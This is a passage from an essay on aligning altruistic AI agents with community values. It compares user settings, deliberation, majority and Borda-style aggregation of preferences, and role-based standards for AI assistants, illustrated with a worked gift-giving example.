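Letting each user decide how much their agent gives would solve Ana's problem and is probably the best approach for private money. But most people never change their settings, so the company's default would still decide how much most agents give, and people who need help would have no say. Some users would also choose to give nothing, or use their agents to hurt others, so individual choice works only within limits that somebody else has set.

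*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that people need to choose principles for AI collectively to avoid some imposing their views on others. One way is deliberation, in which members of a community discuss what an agent should do and try to agree. This lets people give reasons, hear from those who receive help as well as those who give it, and disown habits they aren't proud of, which they can't do when a machine only watches them. But deliberation takes time, and confident speakers and local elders can dominate it, as Okin's cases suggest. People may also agree on a principle such as "give fairly" only because each of them understands it differently.

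If people vote only on a single altruism weight, and each prefers weights closer to their own, the median weight will beat any alternative in a majority vote. In the earlier example, 60 cooks had a w of 0.27 and 40 had a w of 1, so the vote would settle on 0.27 and the 40 generous cooks would have no influence on the result.

Combining people's values gets harder when they vote on whom to help. Suppose a third of a community ranks relatives first, then neighbours, then strangers. Another third ranks neighbours first, then strangers, then relatives, and the rest rank strangers first, then relatives, then neighbours. Two-thirds prefer relatives to neighbours, two-thirds prefer neighbours to strangers, and two-thirds prefer strangers to relatives, so no option beats both of the others. Gabriel notes that social choice theorists have proved many results of this type, which show that any consistent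 way of combining people's rankings violates some mild condition of reasonableness.

Developers already use a kind of voting without calling it that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that when a company trains a language model on ratings from many people, the result is equivalent to a Borda count, in which an option scores according to its place in each person's ranking. Such a count can depend on options that nobody wants most. Suppose 60 people prefer a small gift to a large one, and a large one to nothing. The other 40 prefer a large gift, but would rather give nothing than insult somebody with a small one. The table shows how often people prefer each option to the others:

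| Option | Preferred to a small gift | Preferred to a large gift | Preferred to nothing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gift | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Large gift | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Nothing | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If the company asks only about small and large gifts, the small gift wins with 60%. If it adds "nothing" to the list, the large gift wins, although nobody has changed their mind. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore affect what the system learns about the community.

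Counting everyone equally can also be unfair to those with most at stake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on their ratings will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest giving the people most affected by a decision more weight, or in some cases even a veto. For altruism, this could mean asking people who depend on help what kind of help they want. But somebody must decide who is affected most, and a veto can block help that nearly everybody wants.

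Pluralistic alignment is the broader aim of building AI that serves people with different values instead of a single average. It can involve many systems, or one that adapts to each user. This suits private matters, where Ana and her neighbour can have agents that give different amounts. It doesn't help much when a community shares one food bank or one river. Companies that sort people into groups to serve them better may also make those groups more separate.

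Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, negotiated by everyone with a stake in them. Self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road, for example, and a general assistant should meet our ideal of a good assistant. They think a good assistant would admit that it was unsure what its user wanted, leave hard choices to the user, respect the values behind the user's requests, and refuse to harm others.

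By this standard, a budgeting assistant should carry out Ana's decisions about giving and warn her if a gift might leave her short. It should not use an altruism weight to decide how much of her money to give away. The food bank's agent would have a different standard, based on need. Both could still use what a machine had learned about local giving. The budgeting assistant could tell a newcomer what people usually give when a neighbour dies, and the food bank's agent could avoid offering help in ways that embarrass people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly treat preferences as information about what people care about, not as the target itself.

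This seems the most promising of the alternatives, because it uses cultural learning without treating an average as an instruction. Its main weakness is the negotiation, in which companies, governments and well-organised groups have more power to shape a standard than people who need food parcels. Somebody also has to decide who has a stake. People in different cultures may disagree about what a good assistant is. Some families would think an assistant was doing its job badly if it carried out Ana's decision without first mentioning her cousin's rent.
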